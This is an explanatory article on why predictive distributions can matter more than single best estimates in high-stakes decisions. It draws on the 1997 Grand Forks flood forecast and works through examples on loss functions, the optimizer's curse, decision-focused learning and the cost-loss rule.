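# Probabilistic predictions and single best estimates in high-stakes decisions

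## Point predictions, predictive distributions and the 1997 Grand Forks flood

A *point prediction* is a single number or label that gives a forecaster's best estimate of something unknown, such as a river crest of 49 feet. A *predictive distribution* gives a probability for every possible value, given what the forecaster knows, so it also includes the chance of a crest of 52 or 55 feet. Many statisticians, decision theorists and machine-learning researchers hold that a single number is not enough when much is at stake, because the right action depends on how likely the other outcomes are and what their consequences would be. The question arises wherever people must act before they know the facts, as in flood defence, epidemics and medical diagnosis, and more recently in deciding when to trust the answers of large language models (AI systems that generate text).

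The 49-foot figure is real and comes from a flood. A director at the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, told the Associated Press that the agency later adopted the flood as a case study in forecast uncertainty (MPR News, *Lessons from the flood*, 2007).

### What happened at Grand Forks

Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, lie on the Red River of the North. At the end of February 1997, after a winter of record snow, the Weather Service published an outlook with two possible crests, or peak river levels: 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and 49 feet if precipitation was average. According to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003), city officials took the 49-foot figure, added a 3-foot buffer and prepared for 52 feet. The dikes broke on 18 April, and the river crested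 four days later at about 54.4 feet. The flood caused about $3.6 billion in damage in the two cities, but nobody there died.

The National Weather Service never meant 49 feet, the higher figure in its 1997 outlook, as a maximum. In *Service Delivery*, part of the agency's own assessment after the flood, its survey team concluded that the higher outlook figure had roughly even odds of being exceeded. At East Grand Forks, the river had reached or exceeded that figure in 6 of 12 outlooks between 1980 and 1997, or 5 of 11 before the 1997 flood. The National Research Council noted that forecasts for earlier floods there had also missed by about 10%, which is 5 feet at this height. The agency published neither the exceedance rate nor the past error with the outlook, and expressed its uncertainty only in words.

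The policy researcher Roger Pielke interviewed local decision makers in May 1997 and found that they had interpreted the outlook differently. According to his passage in Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*, some thought the crest would fall between 47.5 and 49 feet. Others took 49 feet as the maximum or as exact, and those who allowed for error allowed anything from 1 to 6 feet. The previous record flood, in 1979, added to the misunderstanding. The Weather Service had forecast 49 feet that year, the river had reached 48.8, and the city had survived. Forecasters meant 49 feet as an alarm because it would be a new record, but many residents took it to mean a flood like the one they had already withstood.

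The forecast also stayed at 49 feet as conditions changed. On 3 April the river model predicted a crest well under 49 feet, but forecasters were reluctant to lower the figure, according to the timeline in the National Weather Service assessment. A blizzard on 5 and 6 April then dropped one to three inches of precipitation on the basin. Forecasters kept 49 feet in the daily statements for another week but removed the phrase about normal precipitation, because precipitation was already above normal. Between 14 and 18 April they raised the figure from 50 feet to 54 in small steps. Each step encouraged crews to add "just one more foot" to the levees, until it was too late to shift their efforts to critical buildings and higher neighbourhoods. Fargo, by contrast, had given up certain streets to save the rest.

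A published margin of error would not necessarily have saved the city. Ten per cent above the 49-foot forecast is 53.9 feet, about half a foot below the actual crest. The council did not specify whether 10% was a typical error or the largest one, and if it was typical, crests above 53.9 feet were to be expected occasionally. The margin would still have shown that a 3-foot buffer, about 6%, was thin. The levees gave way while the river was between 51.6 and 53.0 feet. Nobody can now say whether the cities could have built them much higher in the seven weeks they had.

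### What one number and a few plain words achieved

Grand Forks officials had wanted a single number, and getting one helped in some ways. The first outlook, in mid-February, rated the flood potential only as "severe". The Army Corps of Engineers asked for figures, the Weather Service agreed to publish them, and the Corps used them to justify $8 million in early flood-fighting funds. A specific forecast such as "49 feet, a new record" is very useful to an agency that has to base the release of funds on a threshold.

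After the flood, the survey team asked forecast users what kind of forecast they would prefer, and their answers differed. Some wanted a range of crests, and others wanted a single best estimate. Some would have liked a range but said they would use only the top of it. Others would accept a range only if it was narrow, say two feet, though how narrow it can be depends on how predictable the river is. A few asked for a probability distribution. Morss and Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction*, treat the tension between wanting certainty and risking a missed event as an ethical problem for both forecasters and officials.

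The warning that seems to have moved householders also contained no probability. At a press conference in Washington on 18 March, a Weather Service representative promised "more water than you've ever seen before", and purchases of flood insurance rose sharply. The National Research Council took this as evidence that people had understood. That may be right, but the record snow that winter could also explain the rise. North Dakota's flood insurance coordinator told the Lincoln Daily News (2009) that some people buy cover only in snowy years anyway. By his count, more than 12,000 homeowners had policies in 1997. The federal insurance programme paid $75 million in claims in the city of Grand Forks, according to FEMA's *1997 North Dakota Floods* (2022), a modest sum next to the $3.6 billion lost on the two banks together.

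The Weather Service did change its practice, but mostly in its long-range outlooks. According to the National Weather Service (1998) summary, its official report recommended that forecasters look into estimating the probability that the river would exceed a given level. By 2009 the public outlook for Grand Forks gave a 50% chance of reaching 47.6 feet, as Claims Journal (2009) reported. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, described daily forecasts that still gave one expected water level for each of the next four days, were off by up to several feet and tended to be too low. In 2026 the agency's seven-day forecasts still gave only one level for each forecast time.

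### The basic terms, read off a recent outlook

The long-range outlooks now supply most of the vocabulary this subject needs. The National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Hydrologic Outlook* (2026) of 26 February and the National Weather Service update of 12 March gave these levels for Grand Forks, each for the highest stage over roughly the following ninety days:

| Chance that the river exceeds the level | 26 February | 12 March |
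|---|---|---|
| 95% | 26.9 ft | 24.0 ft |
| 90% | 28.7 ft | 25.0 ft |
| 75% | 31.3 ft | 27.0 ft |
| 50% | 37.1 ft | 32.8 ft |
| 25% | 41.9 ft | 39.0 ft |
| 10% | 43.8 ft | 43.5 ft |
| 5% | 47.3 ft | 47.4 ft |

Each column gives seven points of a predictive distribution. A *quantile* is the value that the quantity stays below with a given probability. In the March column, the 90% quantile is 43.5 feet, so the river has a 10% chance of going higher. The *median* is the 50% quantile, here 32.8 feet. The *mean* is the average of all possible crests, each weighted by its probability. The outlook does not include it, but a rough interpolation puts it near 33.7 feet. It is above the median because the high crests lie further from the middle than the low ones do. A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. The range from 24.0 to 47.4 feet is a 90%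 interval.

*Loss* is a number that measures how bad an outcome is, given the action taken. Suppose a city builds its levees to 52 feet. If the river stops at 50 feet, the loss is the cost of the earth and labour for two unneeded feet of levee, but if it reaches 54, the loss runs to billions of dollars. A later section works through the full calculation with figures like these.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and what then happens. Over many springs, the river should pass a calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. It passed the old Grand Forks outlook in 6 of 12 springs, although nobody had labelled that outlook a median. Twelve springs are too few to show that the outlook was calibrated. A fair coin lands heads between 4 and 8 times in 12 about 85% of the time, and a noticeably biased outlook could easily have produced the same record. (A separate section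 covers what calibration guarantees to a user.) *Sharpness* is how concentrated a distribution is, whether or not it is accurate. The 90% interval was 20.4 feet wide in February and 23.4 feet wide in March, so the later outlook was less sharp. Both properties matter, because a forecaster who ignored the snow and quoted the historical 10% chance of major flooding every March could be well calibrated but would never single out a year like 1997.

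The two columns also show what a user loses by seeing only the median. Between the two dates, the median fell by 4.3 feet, but the level with a 5% chance of being exceeded rose by a tenth of a foot, and the stated chance of reaching major flood stage, 46 feet, rose from 5% to 6%. Anyone following only the median would have relaxed, even though the stated risk to something at 46 feet had not fallen.

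### Chance and missing knowledge

Uncertainty about a crest has two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance variation in the world, such as next month's weather, and remains no matter how well the forecaster understands the river. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which better measurements or a better model could supply.

The 1997 error had some of each, and the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, another part of the assessment, allows a rough division. The April blizzard was chance, as far as anyone in February could tell. The rest had to do with the rating curve, which forecasters use to convert the river's flow into a height on the gauge. Nobody had measured the river above its 1979 record, so the forecasting software extended the curve by logarithmic extrapolation. With the simulated flows of 1997, the extended curve gave a crest about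 3.8 feet too low. Hydraulic analysis attributed 2.0 feet of this to the river's very gentle slope, which lets the same flow stand at different heights at different points in a flood. Bridges accounted for 0.8 feet and a missed peak in the simulated flow for 0.4 feet, while 0.6 feet remained unexplained.

The outlook missed the crest by 5.35 feet. Subtracting the 3.8 feet leaves about a foot and a half for the blizzard and other departures from normal weather. This estimate is crude, but it fits the results elsewhere on the river, where the same blizzard struck and crests came within one or two feet of the outlook. So missing knowledge probably contributed more to the error at Grand Forks than bad luck with the weather. Some of that knowledge did exist. The Corps of Engineers had a different rating curve, drawn up for a project it never built, that with hindsight gave a better estimate of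 the crest.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurry. Forecasters could have known about the five bridges, but their information sheet for the site did not describe them. The effect of the slope is harder to classify. Ice and debris alter the rating curve from year to year, and hydrologists can determine it for a given flood only by measuring the flow during that flood. For a forecaster in February, this variation is effectively random. A finer hydraulic model and crews measuring the flow in April would make much of it knowable.

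A published distribution may include only one of these two kinds of error. The Weather Service produces its present outlook by running a river model forward from current conditions with seventy years of past weather, then ranking the resulting crests. The spread in the table therefore reflects only differences in weather. If the model's rating curve is wrong, all the simulated crests shift together and the interval gets no wider. If the agency had used this method in 1997 with the curve it had then, it would have given some probability to a wet April but still missed the larger part of the error. It has since corrected that particular problem by mapping the riverbed and adding the bridges to its model. Comparing past forecasts with past crests, as the National Research Council suggested, catches both kinds of error, but before 1997 there were no measured floods above 48.8 feet at Grand Forks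 to compare.

### Two forms of the thesis

The claim that single numbers are not enough has a strong and a modest form. In the strong form, every high-stakes decision needs a full predictive distribution. Krzysztofowicz (2001), in *The Case for Probabilistic Forecasting in Hydrology*, comes close to this. He argues that probabilistic forecasts are more scientifically honest, make rational decisions and risk-based warnings possible, and bring economic benefits. By his account, people had argued for such forecasts for almost a century, but most operational systems in hydrology still issued best estimates.

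The modest form of the claim is that a decision needs more than one number whenever losses are uneven, meaning that a mistake in one direction does more harm than an equal mistake in the other. The extra information might be as little as one upper quantile or the size of a typical past error. This form of the claim doesn't cover decisions where losses are even.

Grand Forks supports the modest form fairly well. Underestimating the crest was far more harmful than overestimating it, and with one more number, even just "the odds of passing 49 feet are about even", officials would have known that they were adding their buffer to the middle of the distribution. The case supports the strong form much less, since no decision in the city depended on whether a crest of 44 feet was more likely than one of 46. It is also a single case that became famous because it ended badly, and the springs in which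 the river stayed below the outlook produced no workshop reports.

Pielke argued that misusing a prediction can do more harm than having none, and that towns should look for ways to depend less on forecasts of any kind. Grand Forks has since built dikes that protect it against river levels up to 57 feet, more than two feet above the 1997 crest.

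## What a single best estimate leaves out, and when it is enough

The 12 March outlook for Grand Forks gives at least three numbers that a forecaster could fairly call the best estimate of the crest. The mean is about 33.7 feet, and the median is 32.8 feet. The 90% quantile, 43.5 feet, is the best estimate for a forecaster who considers an underestimate nine times as harmful as an overestimate of the same size. All three come from the same distribution, but each is best under a different loss function, and a request for "the best estimate" doesn't specify which one to use.

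### "Best" depends on the loss

If the loss is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is the median. Raising the forecast by an inch brings it an inch closer to every outcome above it and an inch further from every outcome below, so it lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above. If the loss per inch is nine times as large for underestimates as for overestimates, raising the forecast lowers the expected loss until the probability below it is nine times the probability above it, which happens at the 90% quantile. In general, if the loss is *b* per unit of underestimate and *h* per unit of overestimate, the best forecast is the *b*/(*b* + *h*) quantile.

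The mean is the best forecast under squared error. The expected squared error of a forecast *x* is (*x* − *μ*)² + *σ*², where *μ* is the outcome's mean and *σ*² is its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when *x* = *μ*.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the statistician Tilmann Gneiting argues that anyone who requests a point forecast must either disclose the loss function in advance or name the target, such as the mean or a particular quantile. The meteorologists Murphy and Daan wrote in 1985 that forecasters need such a "directive" and that the score used to judge them should match it, but in practice forecasters often get none. Gneiting quotes a 2009 paper by Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that forecasters asked simply to "predict" may report means, medians or other quantiles,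 while users sometimes presume they are getting means.

A mismatch between forecast and score can make an informed forecaster look worse than an ignorant one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean for the next day. An "optimist" said 5 every day, and a "pessimist" said 0.05. Gneiting scored all three by four common measures, where lower is better. The absolute percentage error divides the error by the outcome, and the relative error divides the error by the forecast.

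| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, reports the mean | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist, always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist, always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Informed, adapts to each score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist beats the informed forecaster on two of the four measures, and the optimist wins on a third. The last row shows that the informed forecaster lacked only the knowledge of which loss would be used to score her. Once she knows it, nobody beats her. With the same knowledge of the outcome, she reports 0.455 times the mean for absolute error and 2.366 times the mean for relative error, about five times as much. The percentage score is the strangest, because its optimal forecast here is as close to zero as possible. A forecast near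 zero can never miss by much more than 100% of the outcome, while any larger forecast misses a tiny outcome by a huge multiple. In three surveys of businesses from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting collects, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this score.

Naming a target doesn't always solve the problem either. Financial risk managers often want the *conditional value-at-risk*, the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. Gneiting proved that no scoring function makes this number, reported by itself, always the best forecast. So users can't score point predictions of it to find the best forecaster, as they can for means and quantiles.

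### The average outcome and the average loss

Even when the mean is correct, an estimate of a plan's harm based only on that mean can be badly wrong. Suppose a clinic must stock a medicine before it knows the demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 doses. Each missing dose causes 9 units of harm and each surplus dose causes 1. Operations researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a seller who must decide each morning how many newspapers to buy.

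A planner who works only with the average demand stocks 100 doses. A spreadsheet that assumes demand will be exactly 100 shows a cost of zero, but the expected cost is 250. Half the time the clinic runs short by an average of 50 doses, which costs 450. The other half, it has an average of 50 doses too many, which costs 50.

The gap between 0 and 250 is an example of *Jensen's inequality*. If a loss is convex in the uncertain quantity (its graph bends upwards, like a bowl or the letter V), the average loss is at least as large as the loss at the average outcome. If the loss is concave (its graph bends downwards), the average loss is at most as large. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if the loss is a straight line over the range of possible outcomes. Sam Savage, a management scientist, popularised the problem as "the flaw of averages".

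The clinic's best stock is the 90% quantile, 180 doses, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. With that stock, it runs short one time in ten, by 10 doses on average, which adds 9 to the expected cost. The rest of the time it has an average surplus of 90 doses, which adds 81. The expected cost is 90, which is 160 less than with a stock of 100.

That difference of 160 is the *expected value of including uncertainty*, a measure that Max Henrion introduced in the 1980s and set out with Granger Morgan in their 1990 textbook *Uncertainty*. It compares the action that would be best if the unknown quantity were certain to equal its mean with the action that is best under the full distribution. The measure is the first action's expected loss minus the second's, with both calculated under the full distribution. An older measure, the expected value of perfect information, compares the second action with what the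 clinic could achieve if it knew the demand in advance. Here that difference is another 90, because a clinic that knew the demand would have no loss.

How much the distribution is worth depends heavily on how uneven the costs are. Keeping the cost of a surplus dose at 1 and varying the cost of a missing one gives:

| Cost of a missing dose | Best stock | Expected cost with 100 doses | Expected cost with best stock | Value of including uncertainty |
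|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 133 | 75 | 67 | 8 |
| 4 | 160 | 125 | 80 | 45 |
| 9 | 180 | 250 | 90 | 160 |
| 19 | 190 | 500 | 95 | 405 |

When a unit of excess stock costs as much as a unit of shortage, using the full distribution instead of a single best estimate saves nothing. The uncertainty still costs 50, so the planner with the spreadsheet has the wrong budget despite having the right stock. When one costs twice as much as the other, which many people would call clearly uneven, the distribution saves only about a tenth of the cost. The case for distributions is strong when the ratio is large, as it often is in high-stakes decisions.

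These savings also assume that the distribution is right. Suppose the forecaster has the correct mean but greatly exaggerates the spread, and demand really varies only between 80 and 120 doses. Stocking 180 doses then has an expected cost of 80, compared with 50 for stocking the mean of 100 and 18 for stocking 116, the true 90% quantile. The expected value of including uncertainty is never negative by definition, but using a bad distribution can easily lead to a worse decision than using an accurate mean alone.

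### Choosing the option with the highest estimate

Decision makers also use single estimates to compare options, such as research projects or treatments, and choose the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who do this should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The average shortfall is 1.54 with ten options and about 2 with thirty, the latter according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer.

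Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that when estimates are unbiased, the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the option it describes. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the truly best option B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least B's estimate minus its true value. B's difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so A's averages zero or more.

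The overestimate shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three true values one standard deviation apart, they originally put the expected disappointment at 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 after a reader found an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). With that spacing, the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If every estimate for an oil field relies on the same inflated figure for the oil in the ground, all the estimates are too high, and choosing among them adds little further bias.

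Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they compare several models on one validation set and report the winner's score, which tends to be inflated. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) attributes this inflation to Jensen's inequality. Because the maximum is a convex function, the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest of the average scores.

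When some estimates are less reliable than others, the option with the highest estimate can be the wrong choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in over-optimism about the value and not in bad decisions, which is right when all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options in advance. Suppose projects of a certain kind have true values that average 0 with a variance of 1. Project A has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 3, and project B has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards the average, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. If the values and errors are normally distributed, A's estimate shrinks to a quarter of its size, or 0.5, and B's shrinks to two thirds, or 1.0, so B now ranks above A.

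The remedy requires a distribution for the true values before the analysis begins, and Ben-Haim asks where that distribution would come from. A manager with records of hundreds of past projects can estimate it reasonably well, but someone choosing among new technologies may have only a guess.

Engineers study a related quantity called *out-of-sample disappointment*. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) defines it as the probability that an action's true expected utility falls below its estimate from data. For an action fixed in advance, this probability approaches one half as the amount of data grows, since an unbiased estimate is too high about as often as it is too low. Choosing the action with the highest estimate raises the probability. In Smith and Winkler's example with three options, each truly worth zero, the highest estimate is below zero only if all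 three are, which happens one time in eight, so the chosen option disappoints seven times in eight.

The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to know the error of each estimate, which a predictive distribution does not automatically supply. An analyst can give every option a full distribution of outcomes, compute the expected values correctly, and still expect too much from the option she chooses if the distributions rest on limited data and she treats them as exact. Simeone notes that disappointment recurs whenever a user replaces uncertain model parameters with their single most likely values. The section on fat tails covers another remedy, using sets of plausible distributions.

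### When the mean is enough

For any action, the expected loss equals the loss at the mean outcome plus a gap that comes from the spread of possible outcomes. A planner who ignores the gap will understate or overstate the expected loss, but will still choose correctly if the gap is the same for every action.

Squared loss has this property, since the gap is the variance *σ*² whatever the forecast or action. Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) established the corresponding result for decisions over many periods, called *certainty equivalence*. It applies when next period's state is a known linear function of the present state and the chosen action, plus a random disturbance that the action does not influence. The loss must also be quadratic, for instance the squared distance from a target plus the squared effort of control. The best action is then the one that would be best if every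 future disturbance were certain to equal its mean, given what is known today. The result holds for the same reason as in the one-period case. As one works backwards from the last period, the variance of each disturbance adds a constant to the expected loss, and what remains is again quadratic in the state.

The result fails when the effect of the action is uncertain. Suppose a room is 10 degrees too cold, and each unit of heating adds 1 degree on average, with a standard deviation of half a degree. A planner who uses the mean chooses 10 units. The expected squared error for *u* units is (10 − *u*)² + 0.25*u*², where the second term comes from the uncertainty and grows with the action. The best choice is 8 units, which has an expected loss of 20, compared with 25 for 10 units. Uncertainty about how well an intervention works therefore changes the best action even under squared loss.

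Squared loss also describes most disasters poorly, because it assigns the same penalty to a levee two feet too high as to one two feet too low.

If the loss is linear in the uncertain quantities, the gap is zero for every action. An ambulance service that wants to minimize average travel time needs only the mean time for each road, even when the times are correlated, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. More generally, *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains that if the uncertain costs enter linearly and the constraints are known, the distribution affects the decision only through its mean. *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) points out that this holds even if the loss is curved in the decision, as long as it is linear in the uncertain quantities.

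This covers many practical problems, including routing, matching and ranking, but only for a *risk-neutral* decision maker, one who cares only about the average. Suppose one route always takes 28 minutes, while another takes 20 minutes four times in five and 50 minutes otherwise. The second is faster on average, at 26 minutes. But if patients are harmed only when the trip takes more than 30 minutes, the second route leads to harm one time in five and the first never does.

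A hospital that expects 20 free beds on average and books 20 patients will often have to turn some away. Liu notes that a plan feasible under the average constraint may be infeasible in many of the actual scenarios, so the planner needs to know how often and how badly the plan fails.

The mean is also misleading when people can adapt later. Suppose a buyer has two suppliers, one charging 10 and the other equally likely to charge 5 or 15. If the buyer can learn the second price before choosing, they pay 5 half the time and 10 the other half, or 7.5 on average. A calculation that uses only the mean prices, which are both 10, overstates this cost and assigns no value to keeping both suppliers available.

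Simeone proves that the predictive distribution is always sufficient for a risk-neutral agent, meaning that nothing else in the data would improve the decision. He describes the distribution as what the agent "needs", which is fair if the utility could be anything. For a particular utility, the mean or one quantile may be enough.

### Fitting one number to the decision

The clinic could also have stocked the right amount using a single number, if someone had told the forecaster to report the 90% quantile. Cristian and colleagues prove more generally that some point forecast leads to the same action as the full distribution in any one-stage problem where the decision and the unknown are the same kind of quantity and the best decision under certainty is to match the unknown exactly. The proof is almost a tautology, since the best action under the distribution can itself be called the forecast.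 The result is still useful in practice, because a model can be trained to output that number directly, without estimating the distribution.

In the usual practice, called *predict, then optimize*, analysts train a model to predict costs or demand with the smallest squared error, then feed its predictions into an optimization program. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training the model on the decision error instead. For each past case, their loss is the true cost of the action the prediction would have led to, minus the cost of the action that was best in hindsight. Researchers now call such methods *decision-focused learning*.

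Replacing squared error can help even in linear problems, where only the mean is needed, because a simple model can't get the mean right everywhere and the choice of loss affects where its errors fall. In an example from Liu, one road has a fixed cost of 1 and the cost of the other depends on conditions, summarized by a number *x* from 0 to 8. The better road changes near *x* = 1. The straight line with the smallest squared error fits the data well overall but puts the change at *x* = 4, while a line with a much worse fit puts it in the right place. The second line's predictions at *x* = 7 may be far off, but that does no harm because the choice there is obvious.

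The method is difficult to train with. Small changes in a prediction usually leave the action unchanged, so the decision error stays constant except for sudden jumps, and standard training gets no signal about which way to adjust the model. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a smoother substitute for the decision error, called SPO+. The method also discards information, because it treats a past case in which the model chose the right action by luck the same as one in which it predicted well.

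Whether fitting a model to the decision beats estimating a distribution first depends on how good the model is. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches for nonlinear problems in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*. If the model's family of distributions contains the true one and there are enough data, estimating the distribution by standard statistical methods and then optimizing gives lower regret (the excess cost over the best possible decision). If the family does not contain the true distribution, fitting the parameters to the decision gives lower regret. Both approaches model the whole distribution but choose its parameters differently, so fitting to the decision does not require a single point estimate. *Diffusion-DFL* (2025) likewise trains a generative model of the full distribution on decision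 quality.

Hong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Contextual Decision Making*, compared estimating the expected cost of each action directly with learning the distribution of outcomes and then averaging the cost over generated scenarios. They found that neither approach is always better. Direct estimation has a narrower target, which helps when data are scarce or the outcome has many dimensions. But thresholds and operating rules can make expected cost change abruptly with circumstances while the distribution changes smoothly, which makes the distribution easier to learn. A learned distribution can also be reused when the objective changes.

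For high-stakes decisions, these results give reasons both for and against fitting a model to the decision. Models of rivers and epidemics are certainly wrong in some respects, which favours doing so. But it requires a loss function that everyone has agreed on in advance and enough past cases in which the decision was close, and a city that has faced one catastrophic flood in a century has few such cases.

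### Which problems need a distribution

If one action is best for every outcome that has a realistic chance of occurring, no distribution will change the decision, though it may still change the budget. If the best action varies, the information needed depends on how the loss changes across the plausible outcomes. The mean is enough when the loss is linear in the outcome or grows with the square of the error. When the loss is steep and errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other, the decision needs a quantile. The clinic's figures suggest that this matters a great deal when the ratio between the two losses is nine to one and rather little when it is two to one. When the loss jumps at a threshold, as when water goes over a levee, the decision needs the probability of crossing that threshold. The next section turns that probability into a rule for action.

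In some problems, no single estimate leads to the best decision. Suppose one of two clinics in a district will need 100 doses and the other none, but nobody knows which. A central depot could hold 100 doses and ship them where needed for a small delivery charge. That is much cheaper than stocking 100 doses at each clinic, and much safer than stocking only one of them. But a planner who treats any particular pair of demands as certain will never use the depot, because shipping straight to the clinics saves the delivery charge. Er and Liu (2025), in *Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation*, found counterexamples of this general kind in networks with several customers, and worked out the conditions under which a suitable point forecast does exist. Reserves, spare capacity and the option to wait are worth paying for only because the outcome is uncertain, so a plan based on one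 number tends to leave them out.

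## How a distribution is turned into an action

To choose an action from a distribution, a decision maker needs a list of the available actions and a utility for each action in each possible state of the world, meaning a number for how good the outcome would be. Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has one of three infections, with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. A targeted drug cures the first infection but seriously harms patients with either of the other two. A broad drug works moderately well against the first two but harms patients with the third. Supportive care is nearly enough for the first infection and has no effect on the others. The utilities in this example are invented.

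| Action | First infection (70%) | Second infection (25%) | Third infection (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: targeted drug | 10 | −20 | −20 | 1.00 |
| B: broad drug | 5 | 5 | −10 | 4.25 |
| C: supportive care | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5.60 |

### Expected utility

The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of its utilities in each possible state, each multiplied by the probability of that state. For the targeted drug this is 0.70 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 1. Supportive care has the highest expected utility of the three actions, 5.6, so a doctor who wants the best average result chooses it. If the doctor instead acts on the most likely state alone, they treat the first infection as certain and choose the targeted drug, which has the lowest expected utility.

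Supportive care is the best action only for the third infection, the least likely one. A doctor who first settled on a diagnosis and then looked up its best treatment would almost never choose supportive care.

Simeone shows that a risk-neutral agent needs nothing from the data beyond the distribution, and the proof is short. The doctor needs a policy, a rule that assigns a treatment to every possible set of test results. The policy's average utility is a weighted sum over those sets, and each term depends only on the treatment chosen for that set, so she can choose the best treatment for each set separately. Utility depends only on the infection and the treatment, so the test results affect that choice only through the probabilities they give to the three infections. Two patients with very different test results but the same probabilities should therefore get the same treatment. Tossing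 a coin between two treatments doesn't help, because the average of their expected utilities is never higher than the larger one.

This argument assumes that the probabilities reflect everything the doctor knows. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a model's probabilities can be accurate given its data and still lead to a worse choice than the doctor could have made. This can happen when she has examined the patient and learned something that was not in the model's data. She then needs probabilities based on both that data and her examination.

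The same paper warns against judging decisions by their outcomes. If a skin lesion has features that most often mean melanoma, a doctor who acts on that has reasoned well even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. And if missing a melanoma would be harmful enough, she should investigate the possibility even when psoriasis is more likely.

### The cost-loss rule

Many high-stakes decisions are a choice between protecting and not protecting against a bad event that either happens or doesn't. Protection costs *C* in both cases. Without protection, the event causes a loss *L*, so if its probability is *p*, the expected loss is *pL*. Protecting is better when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when *p* is greater than the *cost-loss ratio*, *C*/*L*. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives the example of a user whose protection costs a tenth of the loss and who should therefore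 act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

Someone who follows this rule will often pay for protection that turns out to be unnecessary. At a probability of 11%, the event doesn't happen about nine times in ten, but the user in that example is still right to pay every time.

The rule has the same form as the clinic's stocking rule. Protecting when no event occurs wastes *C*, and failing to protect when one does occur costs *L* − *C* more than protection would have. The first amount divided by the sum of the two is *C*/*L*. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) treats the cost-loss rule as a special case of a framework for weather decisions that allows any number of actions and any cost function.

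If protection sometimes fails, *L* has to be the loss it prevents on average. Costs and losses also have to be on the same scale. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes expected loss as very useful when people can measure all outcomes in the same unit, typically money, which is harder when some outcomes are deaths.

### The rule applied to Grand Forks

The 1997 outlook did not include an error spread, so this calculation assumes one. If the crest had a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 49 feet, with a standard deviation of 3 feet, the chance of a crest above 52 feet, the height the city prepared for, would be 16%. If $100 million of extra protection would have prevented all $3.6 billion of damage, the cost-loss ratio would be 100/3,600, or about 3%. The 16% chance is well above that ratio, so the protection would be worth buying. An official who used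 only the 49-foot estimate would expect the crest to stay three feet below the height the city prepared for, and would see no reason to buy more protection.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented spread. The chance of passing 52 feet stays above 3% for any standard deviation of more than about 1.6 feet. With a standard deviation of 5 feet, which is close to the 10% forecast errors in earlier floods, the chance is 27%. If the extra protection had only an even chance of holding, the ratio would double to about 6%, still far below 16%. A city deciding whether to protect itself needs to know only whether the probability is above the threshold, so a rough forecast is often enough.

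Choosing how high to build a levee requires using more of the distribution. Suppose each extra foot costs $25 million, so $100 million buys four feet, and the levee holds until the river rises above its top.

| Levee height | Cost of raising it from 52 ft | Chance that the river passes it | Expected flood damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 ft | $0 | 15.9% | $571 million | $571 million |
| 54 ft | $50 million | 4.8% | $172 million | $222 million |
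| 56 ft | $100 million | 1.0% | $35 million | $135 million |
| 58 ft | $150 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $155 million |

The total is lowest a little above 56 feet. Applying the cost-loss rule to each foot gives the same answer. Another foot is worth buying as long as the chance that the crest falls within it is above 25/3,600, or 0.7%. That chance is 1.3% between 55 and 56 feet and 0.6% between 56 and 57.

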